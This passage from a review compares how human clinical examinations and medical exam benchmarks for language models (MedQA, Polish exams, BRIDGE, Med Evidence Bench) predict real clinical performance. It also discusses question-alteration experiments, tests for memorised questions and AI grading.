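The objective structured clinical examination (OSCE) was an attempt to make clinical examinations fair through standardisation. In the traditional examination, a candidate saw one or two patients and an examiner formed an opinion. This method had serious limitations in both validity and reliability, according to *Techniques for measuring clinical competence* (Newble, 2004). In an OSCE, every candidate faces the same checklist and the same standardised patients, who are trained to present a case the same way each time.

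Vu and Barrows cite studies in which trained standardized patients correctly portrayed, on average, between 90% and 93% of a case's essential features. Yet most large examinations using standardized patients had reliabilities of only about 0.50 to 0.60, mainly because candidates did well on some cases and badly on others. Van der Vleuten and colleagues conclude that an OSCE is as reliable or unreliable as any other method, depending on how widely it samples. Even the traditional oral examination, known for its subjectivity, becomes reliable with enough cases and examiners.

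Checklists can also score experienced doctors below trainees. Swanson, Norman and Linn warn that realistic tests draw out rich behaviour that is difficult to score. The best-known example is *OSCE checklists do not capture increasing levels of expertise* (Hodges, Regehr and colleagues, 1999), in which medical students, residents and experienced family doctors interviewed standardized patients with psychiatric problems. Examiners gave the experienced doctors the best overall ratings, but on the checklists those doctors scored worse than the residents and the students. An experienced doctor who follows a promising lead skips questions that a beginner asks from habit, and loses a checklist mark for each one.

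Later research has been more favorable to checklists. In some OSCEs, checklist marks rose with years of training about as consistently as overall ratings did, so the problem may be how examiners write the lists. One proposed remedy is to count only the findings that distinguish the competing diagnoses. In *Clinically discriminating checklists versus thoroughness checklists* (2014), four clinicians used this principle to shorten checklists of about 20 items for six cases. The researchers compared the long and short versions using the marks of 155 students in Chicago, expecting the short lists to give more valid scores.

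Van der Vleuten and colleagues conclude instead that expert judgement adds information as well as noise. Examiners agree slightly less on overall ratings than on checklist scores, but overall ratings are more consistent from station to station, which more than offsets the disagreement. Anyone grading a chatbot's free-text answers faces the same choice between a list of criteria and an overall rating. A long list can favour a model that mentions everything over one that tells the patient what matters.

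### How far the two kinds of test overlap

If written exams and clinical exams measured the same ability, the cheaper one would do. Finding out takes some care, because both contain random error, which makes the correlation between them look weaker than the true relation. The usual correction is:

corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of test A × reliability of test B)

In the Canadian examination, marks for communication with patients correlated at 0.14 with the written exam. The communication marks had a reliability of 0.41 and the written exam 0.92, so the corrected correlation is 0.14 / √(0.41 × 0.92), or 0.23. The same calculation for the other parts of the clinical exam gives these results:

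| Part of the clinical exam | Reliability | Observed correlation with written exam | Corrected correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem solving | 0.54 | 0.38 | 0.54 |
| History and physical examination | 0.66 | 0.23 | 0.30 |
| Communication | 0.41 | 0.14 | 0.23 |
| Whole exam | 0.77 | 0.40 | 0.47 |

If the two exams tested exactly the same ability, their corrected correlation would be near 1. A correlation of 0.47 means that the abilities measured by the written exam account for about 22% of the variation between candidates in the abilities measured by the clinical exam. The overlap is largest for problem solving, which candidates demonstrated by writing short answers about diagnosis and management after each encounter, and smallest for communication. Vu and Barrows found the same division in other examinations, where skills such as diagnosis formed one group and communication and professional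 behaviour formed a second, independent group.

Swanson, Norman and Linn complain that correlations of this sort tend to be variable and impossible to interpret, and the Canadian ones have their own weaknesses. Candidates generally took the written exam at the end of medical school and the clinical exam during their second or third year after it. Some will have learned faster than others in between, which lowers the correlation even if the two exams test the same thing. The reliability of the communication marks also varied from 0.25 to 0.50 between sittings, although the corrected correlation stays between about 0.2 and 0.3 whichever figure one uses.

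Other researchers have found much more overlap. Schuwirth and van der Vleuten report that students' marks on a written test about clinical skills corresponded surprisingly well to their marks in an OSCE. Van der Vleuten and colleagues explain such results by arguing that what a test measures depends far more on the task than on the form of the answer. For example, a written question on how to examine a painful knee has much more in common with an OSCE station where the candidate examines one than with a station where the candidate must tell a patient that she is dying.

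Based on the human evidence, MedQA questions should be a fair guide to decisions about cases that someone has already worked up, but a poor guide to the conversation that produces such a case. Even the first of these conclusions relies on a correlation among people who learned medicine from books and patients at the same time.

### The same doctors in an examination and at work

Doctors know when they are taking a clinical examination. Rethans, Sturmans and colleagues (1991), in *Does competence of general practitioners predict their performance?*, compared what the same doctors did when they knew they were being examined and when they did not. They invited all 442 general practitioners in the Dutch province of Limburg to accept visits from standardized patients at unannounced times. Of the 137 who agreed, 36 received the visits, and 34 of those also took the examination.

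During normal surgery hours, each doctor saw four incognito patients: one with a tension headache, one with acute diarrhoea, one with a painful shoulder and one with diabetes who needed a check-up. No doctor spotted any of them. Five months later, the doctors came to the medical school and saw the same four cases played by different people. The researchers told them to do their best and take as long as they needed. In both settings, the patients recorded what the doctor did, using national standards that classed actions as obligatory, intermediate (harmless but inessential) or superfluous.

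| Across the four cases | In the surgery | In the examination |
|---|---|---|
| Obligatory actions, out of 68 | 37.1 | 49.1 |
| Superfluous actions | 9.1 | 20.3 |
| All actions | 54.7 | 81.8 |
| Total time, in minutes | 38.7 | 55.6 |

The doctors performed 49% more actions in the examination than in their own practices. They carried out 72% of the obligatory actions in the examination and 55% at work, so many of their omissions at work did not come from ignorance. But they also performed more than twice as many superfluous actions in the examination. Obligatory actions made up a larger share of what they did at work, so by that measure they performed better there.

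More surprisingly, the total each doctor did in the examination had almost no correlation with the total they did at work (−0.04). With only 34 doctors, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.37 to 0.30, so a modest correlation is possible but a strong one is unlikely. Rethans and colleagues admit that four cases are also too few to show how these doctors handle patients in general. But case specificity cannot explain the lack of correlation, because the doctors faced the same four cases both times.

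Rethans and colleagues also report a more hopeful result. They divided each doctor's efficiency, meaning the share of actions that were obligatory, by the time the consultations took. This score correlated at 0.45 between examination and practice, and they conclude that an examination can predict practice if efficiency and time are taken into account. That conclusion seems generous, because efficiency alone had a correlation close to zero, while consultation time alone had one of 0.49. The 0.45 may show little more than that doctors who are quick in one setting are also quick in the other.

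Doctors did worst on the diabetes check-up, completing only 34% of the obligatory actions in the surgery. They explained that they would normally spread such a check-up over several visits. Observing a single consultation made reasonable practice look like neglect, so tests of real work can mislead just as examinations can. Rethans and other colleagues later accounted for such influences in their Cambridge Model, in which a doctor's performance depends on competence, personal factors such as health, and the system the doctor works in, including the time it allows.

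A chatbot is not under pressure from waiting patients, so this gap between exam and clinical performance does not apply to it. But the person typing to it may be in a hurry or too frightened to describe their symptoms properly, and an exam that leaves this person out cannot measure the effect of that hurry or fear.

### Communication marks and later complaints

Tamblyn and colleagues studied whether the Canadian clinical examination predicted anything that patients would notice. They followed 3,424 doctors who took it between 1993 and 1996 and then practised in Ontario or Quebec. By 2005, regulators had investigated and upheld at least one complaint against 17.1% of them. Most of these complaints were about communication or quality of care.

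A communication mark two standard deviations lower was associated with a 38% higher rate of upheld complaints (95% confidence interval 18% to 61%). Doctors in the bottom quarter had 4.26 upheld complaints per 100 years of practice, compared with 2.51 for doctors in the top quarter. The association is impressive because the mark came from only three or four cases and had a reliability of 0.41, and random error in the mark would have hidden part of the association. It also held after adjustment for the doctors' results in the most predictive part of the written exam, so watching candidates talk to patients added information that the written results did not contain.

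But the clinical exam's other marks, for taking a history and examining the patient and for problem solving, had no relation to complaints. The written exam predicted complaints better than these marks did. Complaints rose by 25% for the same drop of two standard deviations in multiple-choice marks, and by 51% for that drop in marks on a set of written problems about clinical decisions. The confidence intervals overlap, so the order of these predictors is uncertain, but the strongest estimate in the study came from the written problems.

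Those written problems, 36 to 40 "key feature" problems, were unusual in concentrating on the steps in a case where doctors tend to make mistakes that affect the patient. Candidates wrote their answers or chose them from a menu, and lost marks for leaving out a necessary action as well as for choosing a wrong one. Candidates who scored two standard deviations lower on these problems had a 77% higher rate of complaints about quality of care in particular. Tamblyn and colleagues suggest that the focus on error-prone steps explains why the problems predicted complaints when the history-taking checklists did not, and they recommend selecting OSCE content in the same way.

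Complaints are an imperfect measure of care. A rude doctor may attract more of them than a negligent one, and busy doctors see more patients who could complain. Even so, the study is evidence against the assumption that a more realistic test is automatically more valid. A written benchmark focused on models' dangerous omissions might reveal more about safety than a lifelike consultation marked for thoroughness.

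### The end of Step 2 Clinical Skills

The United States also required a clinical exam, USMLE Step 2 Clinical Skills, from 2004 to 2020. Candidates had to see a series of standardized patients and meet a separate standard for communication. The USMLE programme suspended it because of the Covid-19 pandemic and announced in January 2021 that it would not bring the exam back.

Opponents of the USMLE's Step 2 Clinical Skills exam had objected from the start to its cost and to the lack of evidence that a one-day test could predict how a doctor would practise. Critics of the USMLE as a whole add that nearly everyone who takes it eventually passes, so it keeps out few bad doctors. Archer and colleagues record this complaint in their review of licensing examinations.

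Supporters could point to public approval of such tests and, from 2007, to the Canadian results. They could also point to the test's effect on teaching. Archer and colleagues cite a survey of American medical educators in which more than a third said their school had changed the objectives, content or emphasis of its curriculum after the test came in.

The Canadian study gives some support to both sides. It shows that a communication test can identify doctors who are more likely to upset or fail their patients. But the difference between the top and bottom quarters was one extra upheld complaint in about 57 years of practice, and most upheld complaints led to a warning at most. Tamblyn and colleagues also estimated that a fair pass mark for communication would need 10 to 14 cases. By the Spearman-Brown formula, that would raise the reliability from 0.41 to about 0.65 to 0.75, at several times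 the expense.

The argument about cost is much weaker for a language model. Researchers can test it in thousands of simulated consultations with other software playing the patients, and nobody has to travel to a test centre. Several groups have already run such simulations.

### How examinations change what students learn

Students tailor their preparation to the test they expect, including its flaws. Van der Vleuten and colleagues recall that when Maastricht's medical school introduced OSCEs, students immediately began memorising the checklists, and their performances at the stations became trivial. Swanson, Norman and Linn warn that every high-stakes examination, whatever its format, affects teaching and learning in unpredictable ways.

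In their classic 1983 study, Newble and Jaeger described a medical school that had replaced its final-year clinical examination with ratings by ward supervisors. Students soon realized that hardly anyone failed the ward ratings but that they had a real risk of failing the written paper, so they spent their time with books instead of patients. They went back to the wards when the school introduced a new clinical examination that they could fail.

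## Experiments that alter the exam questions given to models

Language models often fail an exam question they had answered correctly when researchers change a detail that has little to do with medicine. In these experiments, researchers keep the patient and the medical facts the same, change something that should not matter to a person who knows the answer, such as the order of the options, and measure how far accuracy falls. They compare each model with itself, so the experiments avoid most of the confounding that weakens the cohort studies of doctors.

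A fall is easier to measure than to explain. At least four things can cause one, and each needs its own control.

| Possible cause of a fall | Control |
|---|---|
| The model had memorised the question and its answer | Use questions published after the model's training, or test whether it can reproduce the old ones |
| The model found the answer by comparing and eliminating options | Remove the options, or show the options without the question |
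| The model is sensitive to order, labels or wording | Change only these, and leave the correct option in the list |
| The altered question is harder for anyone | Give both versions to doctors |

### Replacing the correct answer

Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, took 100 MedQA questions and replaced each correct option with "None of the other answers". A clinician checked whether this was now the right choice, which left 68 questions. Six models answered both versions and reasoned step by step in writing. DeepSeek-R1 fell from 92.6% to 83.8% and OpenAI's o3-mini from 95.6% to 79.4%. Both are reasoning models, trained to work through a problem at length before answering. Llama 3.3 70B, which is not, fell from 80.9% to 42.6%, and the other three lost between 26 and 37 points. (The sample is small, and the published confidence intervals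 seem to come from 74 questions instead of 68, since every limit is a multiple of 1/74.)

Bedi and colleagues argue that a model that reasoned through the cases would have kept its score, because the clinical reasoning had not changed. That follows only if the altered question is no harder than the original, and it probably is harder. Instead of finding one option that fits, a candidate has to be sure that every remaining option is wrong, including the second best.

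Many of the 32 questions that failed the clinician's check presumably did so because another option became defensible once the best one was removed. Licensing questions often ask for the best treatment or the most likely diagnosis among those listed, so changing the list can change the answer. In the question about the pregnant woman with a bladder infection, a doctor might well choose ampicillin if nitrofurantoin were not listed. Ampicillin is considered safe in pregnancy, although many of the bacteria involved resist it, and it is then unclear whether "none of these" is the right answer.

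Wen, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Context Matching is not Reasoning*, made the same substitution with eight models on four benchmarks, including MedQA and MedBullets. The journal version of December 2025 adds a fifth benchmark. They used sets of 100 questions that the models had already answered correctly. All the models got many of these questions wrong when "None of the above" was the correct answer. When the researchers removed that option from the list and mentioned it only in the instructions, most models answered fewer than 40% of the questions correctly.

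The largest experiment uses Polish examinations for doctors, dentists, pharmacists and laboratory specialists. In *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams*, Lasik, Pokrywka and colleagues (2026) added more than 15,000 questions to an existing collection, bringing the total to 38,431, and could alter 26,077 of them. They tested 21 open-weight models and no flagship commercial ones. Averaged over three kinds of alteration, the best model, Qwen3.5-122B, lost about 28 points on the English-language exams and 31 on the Polish-language ones. Fifteen of the other 20 models lost more than it did on the English-language exams, and nine lost more on the Polish-language ones.

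One of the three alterations was again to make "none of the answers is correct" the right choice. These are some results from the final examination that Polish medical graduates take, which has five options per question:

| Model and language of the exam | Original questions | "None" correct |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, English | 89.0% | 57.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, English | 82.6% | 14.1% |
| PLLuM-70B, English | 74.6% | 5.0% |
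| MediPhi, English | 63.5% | 20.1% |
| MediPhi, Polish | 33.5% | 61.0% |

Random guessing would score 20% on the altered questions. PLLuM-70B scored 5%, so its failure can't be mainly ignorance, and it must have been avoiding the "none" option. In Polish, the score of MediPhi, a small medical model, nearly doubled when the right answers were removed, which Lasik and colleagues attribute to a bias towards "none". That rise doesn't show that MediPhi had learned medicine. The falls in the other models' scores are likewise poor evidence of how much medicine they lack, because they mostly measure how readily a model rejects all the other options.

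That willingness may depend on whether the model can write out its reasoning before answering. In the Polish experiment, the models could output only the answer, which could explain why a strong model from 2026 lost 32 points on the graduates' exam when o3-mini, a much older model, lost 16 on MedQA. The Polish team also picked its questions with pattern-matching software rather than a clinician's judgement. If around a third of those questions would have failed a clinician's check, even a perfect candidate would have lost marks.

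### Changing the order, labels and instructions

Experiments that keep the correct option in the list test sensitivity to form more cleanly. Wen and colleagues shuffled the options, then expanded the list to 26 by adding options from other MedQA questions. The five larger models mostly kept their answers, although those without reasoning training lost some with 26 options. The three smaller models lost far more, even after a simple shuffle. Wen and colleagues conclude that small models had memorised answers and repeated them regardless of the options' new positions.

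Lucky guesses could produce much of the same pattern. The smallest models scored about 55% on the MedQA questions. A model would get that score if it knew 40% of the answers and guessed the rest by position among four options, and more than a quarter of its correct answers would then be lucky guesses. After a shuffle, only one in four of those guesses would still be right, so the model would keep about 80% of its correct answers without having memorised anything. The team drew the small models' questions from those that all eight models had answered correctly, which removes many lucky guesses but not all.

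In another version, Wen and colleagues supplied an answer and asked whether it was true or false. The small models did better here than after shuffling, which the team read as a sign that the models had the knowledge but had been using a memorised shortcut. The comparison is uneven, because a guess is right half the time on a true-or-false question. Two reasoning models, o1 and QwQ-32B, became noticeably worse at confirming correct answers when the other options were hidden. That may not be a fault, since it is harder to agree that a diagnosis is the most likely one without knowing the alternatives.

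*ReMedQA* (Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues, 2026) presents each question from three existing benchmarks in seven versions, including one with Roman numerals instead of letters, one with no labels, one with the correct option always last, and one that asks for all the wrong options. A model gets credit for a question only if it answers all seven versions correctly. Across 11 models, those with high accuracy on the standard version often scored much lower on this stricter measure, and medical training did not make models more consistent.

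The measure is strict, though, because a model must answer all seven versions of a question correctly. A model that got 90% on each version would score 90% if it always missed the same questions, but only 48% (0.9⁷) if its mistakes fell at random on each version. A low score therefore shows that a model misses different questions in different versions, which a single accuracy figure can't show. But two of the seven versions, the one that asks for the wrong options and the one that replaces the right answer with "none", change the task as well as its appearance.

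Instructions can affect scores more than any of these changes. An earlier protocol for the Polish exams gave models a sample answer naming option B. Lasik and colleagues removed the sample and restricted what the models could output. With the same questions, Qwen3.5-9B's score on the English version of the graduates' exam rose from 2.4% to 78.5%, while the best model's average changed by less than a point. A similar difference in protocol may explain the 46-point disagreement over Llama 4 Maverick's MedQA score.

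### Taking the options away

Removing the answer options tests whether a model can produce the answer instead of recognising it. Nananukul and Kejriwal did this with 2,576 questions from MedQA, MedMCQA and MedBullets, and had another model, Claude Sonnet 5, compare each free-text answer with the answer key. Average accuracy across twelve models fell from 82.3% to 50.9%, and every model lost between 24 and 40 points. GPT-5.6 Luna, the best without options, went from 94.7% to 76.5% on MedQA.

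They interpret much of this loss as a measure of how far models rely on the options, which would make it similar to the cueing that examiners see in human candidates. Some of the loss must be cueing, but some comes from questions that make no sense without their options. One MedMCQA item, for example, asks only for "the true statement" about a child's second molar, which could have countless correct answers. Cocchieri and colleagues screened for such items before writing their open version. They kept only about 3,000 of the 4,183 MedMCQA questions, but 1,259 of the 1,273 from MedQA. Unanswerable questions are therefore a serious problem for the MedMCQA result but a minor one for MedQA, where average accuracy still fell by 29 points.

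The models may also have reasoned less on the open questions. Without the options, MedGemma 27B used about 180 tokens (words or pieces of words) per question, counting the question itself, which left hardly any room for reasoning. With the options, it used about 1,600. MedGemma 27B and the smaller MedGemma model, both trained on medical text, had the two largest falls in the study. Nananukul and Kejriwal suggest that medical training makes models rely more on options, but it is at least as plausible that these two models answered the open questions without working through the case.

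Grading adds uncertainty because an AI judge can be too lenient or too strict. Lasik and colleagues had six medical experts mark models' answers to open questions. In the 743 usable cases, the experts accepted 30% of the answers and the AI judge accepted 36%. The judge tended to pass answers that contained the expected words alongside an error. It also tended to fail valid answers to questions that had become ambiguous without their options, while the experts usually accepted them. Nananukul and Kejriwal had a veterinarian, rather than a physician, check 50 of their own judge's verdicts, and the veterinarian agreed with 49.

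Hiding the question gives better evidence that models exploit the answer options. Some of the large models that Cocchieri and colleagues tested chose the right option more than half the time without seeing the question, when chance would give 25%, so they can't have been diagnosing a patient. Perhaps the correct option tends to look different from the others, or perhaps a strong model can infer the question from the options, such as four drug names.

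Another of the Polish alterations removes the answer options, which makes elimination less useful. One question lists three statements about complications of chemotherapy, of which 1 and 2 are true. The original options are "1, 2", "all of the above", "1, 3", "2 only" and "3 only". A candidate who knows only that statement 3 is false can cross out three options and has an even chance of guessing correctly. In the altered version, the candidate must list the true statements. The same knowledge now leaves three possible answers (1, 2, or both), so the chance falls to one in three. Qwen3.5-122B dropped from 83.5% to 63.0% on questions of this kind in the English version of the graduates' exam. The altered question measures knowledge better, but it would also be harder for a medical student.

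### Tests for memorised questions

Models trained on the benchmark questions may simply recall the answers. To test for this, Nananukul and Kejriwal showed each model only the answer options and asked it to write the question they belonged to. The two strongest models produced a matching question about one time in four, and the weakest about one time in eleven.

Models were nearly as accurate on the questions they could not reconstruct as on the full set, which suggests that memorization was not the main source of their scores. GPT-5.6 Luna answered 88.6% of the questions it could not reconstruct correctly, compared with 89.8% of all questions, and Qwen 3.7 Plus answered 88.0% and 89.6%. Models scored an average of 7.4 points higher on questions they could reconstruct, but easy questions are probably also easier to guess from their answer options. On the same question, models that could reconstruct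 it were not significantly more likely to answer correctly than models that could not (odds ratio 1.07, p = 0.43).

Models may not need to have memorized a question to reconstruct it. Two AI raters reviewed 120 of the successful attempts and judged that 107 could have come from the answer options and ordinary textbook knowledge. In a further test, models saw the first half of each of 180 questions and had to write the rest. Telling them which dataset the question came from made almost no difference to how closely their text matched the original (22.4 against 22.3 on a 100-point scale of overlap), and near-exact copies were very rare.

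These tests check for recitation. They would miss a model that could not recite a question but could have learned to connect a pattern of symptoms with the answer marked correct. New questions are a stronger control, and the Polish exams include them every year. On the English versions of the final medical and dental exams, Lasik and colleagues found no visible decline in accuracy on recent editions, which most of the models could not have seen.

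They also gave six models a quiz meant to estimate how much of an exam has leaked into training. The model must pick out the original wording of a question from altered copies. For Qwen3.5-35B, the estimate was about 9% for the 2015 exams and 10% for the spring 2026 exams, which the researchers say could not have leaked. The quiz evidently gives estimates of this size even when nothing has leaked, which is a good reason to distrust any contamination estimate that lacks a comparison with unleaked exams.

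Memorisation therefore seems to add little to the scores of strong models and is unlikely to explain falls of 30 points. The evidence for this conclusion is weaker for small models, but even there, the results from shuffling the answer options don't distinguish memorised answers from lucky guesses.

### The missing human comparison

The explanation that researchers have tested least is that the altered questions are simply harder. Bedi and colleagues had no human participants. The human scores that Nananukul and Kejriwal cite are for the original questions. In the Polish study's grading exercise, doctors marked answers rather than sitting the exam themselves.

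Wen and colleagues expect that people would do well on their altered questions. They argue that people struggle to remember medical facts but apply the ones they know fairly consistently, while models recall facts well but apply them inconsistently. They concede that people would also become inconsistent if "none of the above" appeared next to a correct answer, because candidates learn exam tactics. The expectation is reasonable for shuffled options and Roman numerals. A doctor who knew that nitrofurantoin was right would probably still choose it if it moved from E to B. The expectation is much less justified for "none" questions and questions without options, because they require more of the candidate.

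A simple experiment would show whether the fall in a model's score is specific to machines. Doctors would take both the original and altered versions of the exam, half of them starting with each, and researchers would subtract the doctors' fall from the model's. If doctors dropped from 87% to 71% on the questions that Bedi and colleagues used, o3-mini's 16-point fall would not be evidence of a weakness specific to machines. If doctors lost only two points, harder questions would not explain most of o3-mini's fall.

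### Consequences for scoring and generalisation

In Kane's terms, these experiments bear mainly on scoring and generalisation. For scoring, they show that a change of instructions can move a model from near zero to a good pass, so a low score means little until someone has read the raw outputs. The answer key needs checking too. Nananukul and Kejriwal had Claude Opus 5.5 examine the 107 questions that all twelve of their main models had missed, and it flagged the key as wrong, outdated, ambiguous or no better than another option in 65 of them. No clinician has confirmed this. Only 12 of the 107 questions are from MedQA, so bad keys can't be distorting the top MedQA scores much.

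A strong model that gets 95% on MedQA would probably do about as well on new multiple-choice questions of the same type and difficulty. The results on questions the models could not reconstruct and on recent Polish exams both support this. However, the score does not carry over to the same medical content in another format. GPT-5.6 Luna scored 94.7% on MedQA with the answer options and 76.5% without them. The share of questions it can answer unaided probably lies between those two figures, and better grading would narrow the range.

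Some of the researchers also draw conclusions about clinics. Bedi and colleagues write that a system whose accuracy drops from 80% to 42% when a pattern is disrupted would be unreliable in clinical settings. Wen and colleagues call the failure to reject a list of wrong options dangerous. It could be, for example, if a patient with a stomach ulcer asks whether to take ibuprofen or aspirin, and the right answer is neither. But a model that avoids "none of the above" in an exam may still answer "neither" in a conversation, where it doesn't have to pick a letter, and no experiment in this group tested whether it would.

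Testing whether a model asks for missing information would require a different kind of study. However the researchers rearrange the options, the model still receives a finished case and gives one answer. *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Ren, Fan and colleagues, 2026) points out that exam-style questions often lack clinically essential context. Altering the options does not supply that context. A model could answer all seven versions of every question correctly and still fail to ask the patient about the ulcer.

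## Whether exam scores predict models' scores on clinical tasks

Models with higher exam scores tend to do better on tasks closer to medical practice, but the correlation is moderate, and much weaker among the strongest models. The evidence comes from studies that compare many models' exam scores with their scores on tasks such as interpreting hospital records or advising on a real patient's case. These studies are the closest equivalent to the cohort studies of doctors, but they measure performance on a second test rather than what happened to patients.

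*Beyond the Leaderboard* (2025), a checklist for developers of medical benchmarks, includes this comparison among its criteria. A developer gets full marks for even preliminary evidence, such as a small clinical validation.

### MedQA questions matched to hospital records

Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2025), in *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity*, argue that nobody has good reason to assume that licensing exams serve the same purpose for models as for people. They found that 60% of the 100 most cited papers on medical language models relied on public benchmarks built from exams. They propose that hospitals test these benchmarks against their own records and publish the results, which they could do without sharing any patient data.

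They tried this with MedQA at a large academic medical centre. For each question whose correct answer was a drug or a diagnosis, they found ten patients whose doctor had named it in the assessment and plan. For a question with the answer nitrofurantoin, for example, they would find ten patients whose plans mentioned nitrofurantoin. Seven models then answered the exam questions and the matched cases. The last column of the table is calculated from the published figures and assumes that every question counts equally.

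| Model | MedQA | Hospital cases | Hospital cases, if MedQA answer right | Hospital cases, if MedQA answer wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PMY MedLlama | 75% | 36% | 45% | 9% |
| GPT-4 | 71% | 28% | 29% | 26% |
| JSL MedLlama | 61% | 37% | 49% | 18% |
| Chimera Llama | 60% | 45% | 48% | 41% |
| Biomerge | 57% | 36% | 49% | 19% |
| Llama 3 | 54% | 48% | 56% | 39% |
| Orpomed | 49% | 24% | 38% | 11% |

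Across seven models, the correlation between MedQA scores and scores on hospital cases is −0.06. Llama 3, for example, had the second-lowest MedQA score but did best on the hospital cases. Without GPT-4, which often gave no answer on the hospital notes, the correlation is 0.18. Seven models are too few to establish even the "modest" relation that Alaa and colleagues describe. The 95% confidence interval around −0.06 runs from about −0.78 to 0.73.

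They also calculated how often each model was right on the hospital cases that matched its correct MedQA answers. They expected this figure to approach 100% for a perfectly valid benchmark, and were disappointed that it was only a little higher than each model's overall accuracy on hospital cases. Their judgment is too harsh. Hospital cases may be more difficult than exam questions, which would lower the figure even if the exam were an excellent predictor. The overall accuracy also includes the cases that matched correct answers, so a fairer comparison is with the cases that matched wrong ones. Accuracy was on average 22 points higher on cases that matched correct answers than on those that matched wrong ones. Knowledge shown on the exam does seem to help with patients' notes, even though total MedQA scores did not predict which of these models would do best.

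The matching was rough, since a plan may mention nitrofurantoin for a different problem from the one in the exam question, such as preventing repeated infections. Alaa and colleagues accept that matching on the answer may not be the best way to find similar cases. They also found that hospital notes contain far more medical concepts than MedQA vignettes do, and note that many details in a patient's record are irrelevant to the decision at hand. MedQA also has a disproportionate number of questions about diagnosis rather than treatment.

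### 702 clinical evaluations

In a larger comparison, *Questioning Our Questions*, Kim and Yoon (2025) collected 702 evaluations of 85 models from 168 studies, each of which had compared at least three models on a clinical task. For each task, they compared the models' ranking with their ranking on each of 15 benchmarks, using Spearman's rho, a measure of correlation between rankings. MedQA was the best predictor of rankings on clinical tasks, with a rho of 0.59. The medical benchmarks predicted one another better, with an average rho of 0.79.

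Kendall's tau, another measure of agreement between rankings, is easier to interpret. For MedQA it was 0.52. Ignoring ties, about 76% of pairs of models were in the same order on MedQA as in the clinical study, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

MedQA scores predicted models' results best for treatment, clinical knowledge and diagnosis. They were less predictive for communicating with patients, overall management and extracting information from clinical text. Doctors' exams had a similar pattern, in which written and clinical tests overlapped most in problem solving and least in communication.

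The correlation of 0.59 probably overstates how well MedQA predicts scores on clinical tasks, because many of the "clinical" evaluations were themselves exams. Two-thirds used multiple-choice questions, and 39% drew their material from quizzes or specialist board examinations. The correlation was considerably lower for evaluations based on patient vignettes or on questions that patients often ask. However, chance may have lowered the overall figure, because the average task compared fewer than four models. Chance therefore strongly affected each ranking, and random error tends to weaken correlations. Kim and Yoon also had to estimate the 42% of medical benchmark scores that were unpublished, but this seems a smaller problem because, in a check, their estimates were off by about two points on average.

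Scores on benchmarks with no medical content also correlated with clinical performance, at 0.54 for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and 0.52 for HumanEval, a programming test. If mathematics scores predict clinical performance almost as well as medical exam scores do, MedQA may predict it largely because stronger models are better at nearly everything. A high MedQA score would then be a useful sign only if developers had raised it by improving the model overall. Training a model on exam questions could raise its score without improving its other abilities.

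### BRIDGE

Wu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *BRIDGE*, tested 95 models on 87 tasks made from health records, case reports and online consultations in nine languages. The tasks included triage, diagnosis, finding symptoms in a note and assigning billing codes. Without worked examples, the best model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, scored 44.8 out of 100 and DeepSeek-R1 scored 44.2. Another study had given DeepSeek-R1 a score of 92 on USMLE questions, and Wu and colleagues call the discrepancy "sobering". (The announcement by the hospital group behind the benchmark, Mass General Brigham's *New Benchmark Evaluates AI for Everyday Patient Care*, attributes the 92 and the 44.8 to the same model, but they belong to different ones.)

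Subtracting a model's BRIDGE score from its exam score doesn't show how much ability the model loses outside exams, because BRIDGE averages different kinds of scores, some of which are hard to raise. DeepSeek-R1 scored highest of all 95 models on two of the tasks, with 87.6 for judging whether one statement follows from another and 9.9 for assigning medical billing codes. No doctors attempted the tasks, and many excellent doctors would probably assign billing codes badly.

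Some of the low scores also reflect unfamiliarity with the task. When the researchers added five randomly chosen worked examples to the prompt, Gemini-1.5-Pro's score rose from 43.8 to 55.5. Five examples are too few to teach it much medicine, but they would have shown it what kind of answer each task required.

Comparisons within BRIDGE are more informative, because every model does the same tasks and is scored the same way. Most models with extra medical training did worse than comparable general models. Llama-3.1-8B-UltraMedical scored 20.2, while Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the general model of the same size, scored 29.0. Wu and colleagues suspect that developers built many medical models on outdated general ones and relied too much on medical question datasets. They did not give both kinds of model an exam, so they can't show that the training that lowered BRIDGE scores also raised exam scores.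 Kim and Yoon likewise found no substantial advantage for medical models in the studies they collected, and suggest that the models were overfitted to such datasets.

### Med Evidence Bench

*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026), the most recent of these comparisons, tests ten models on three kinds of task in Chinese. The benchmark is called Med Evidence Bench.

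| Level | Items | What the model has to do | Range of scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guideline knowledge | 319 | Choose the answer that a clinical guideline recommends | 0.975 to 0.997 |
| Standardised scenarios | 852 | Answer a stated clinical question from the facts supplied | 0.292 to 0.658 |
| Real-world scenarios | 365 | Interpret a patient's full laboratory report without being told what the problem is | 0.182 to 0.447 |

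On the scenarios, a model earns points by meeting weighted criteria in a rubric written by physicians, but it gets nothing for an item if its answer contains a safety-critical error. Zhao and colleagues warn that the levels differ in format, marking and difficulty, so the drop in scores has more than one cause. They also tested no physicians, who might have scored well below 1 on these rubrics too.

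In the real-world scenarios, the models lost most of their points by leaving things out. They earned 77% of the points for noticing the relevant information in the report, 17% for matching it to published evidence and 16% for recommending what to do next. The evidence criteria were harsh because an answer had to name a supporting source, usually a Chinese guideline, although the prompt asked only for an interpretation of the case. The low score for recommendations is harder to excuse, but some models may have lost points by being brief, since longer answers earned more. The models rarely made the errors on the physicians' list, such as misusing a threshold or altering a test result, and scored 0.955 for avoiding them.

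This benchmark can't show whether guideline knowledge predicts performance on the scenarios. All ten models answered between 311 and 318 of the 319 knowledge questions correctly, so their ranking on those questions is mostly chance. Knowledge scores had correlations of −0.18 and −0.40 with scores on the two kinds of scenario, which Zhao and colleagues rightly call uninformative. Scores on one kind of scenario also barely predicted scores on the other (rho 0.19, confidence interval −0.51 to 0.73). OpenEvidence, a search tool for doctors, ranked seventh on the standardised scenarios and first on the laboratory reports. Performance on one realistic task may be a poor guide to performance on another, as with doctors' performance tests.

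### NOHARM: real consultations and rated actions

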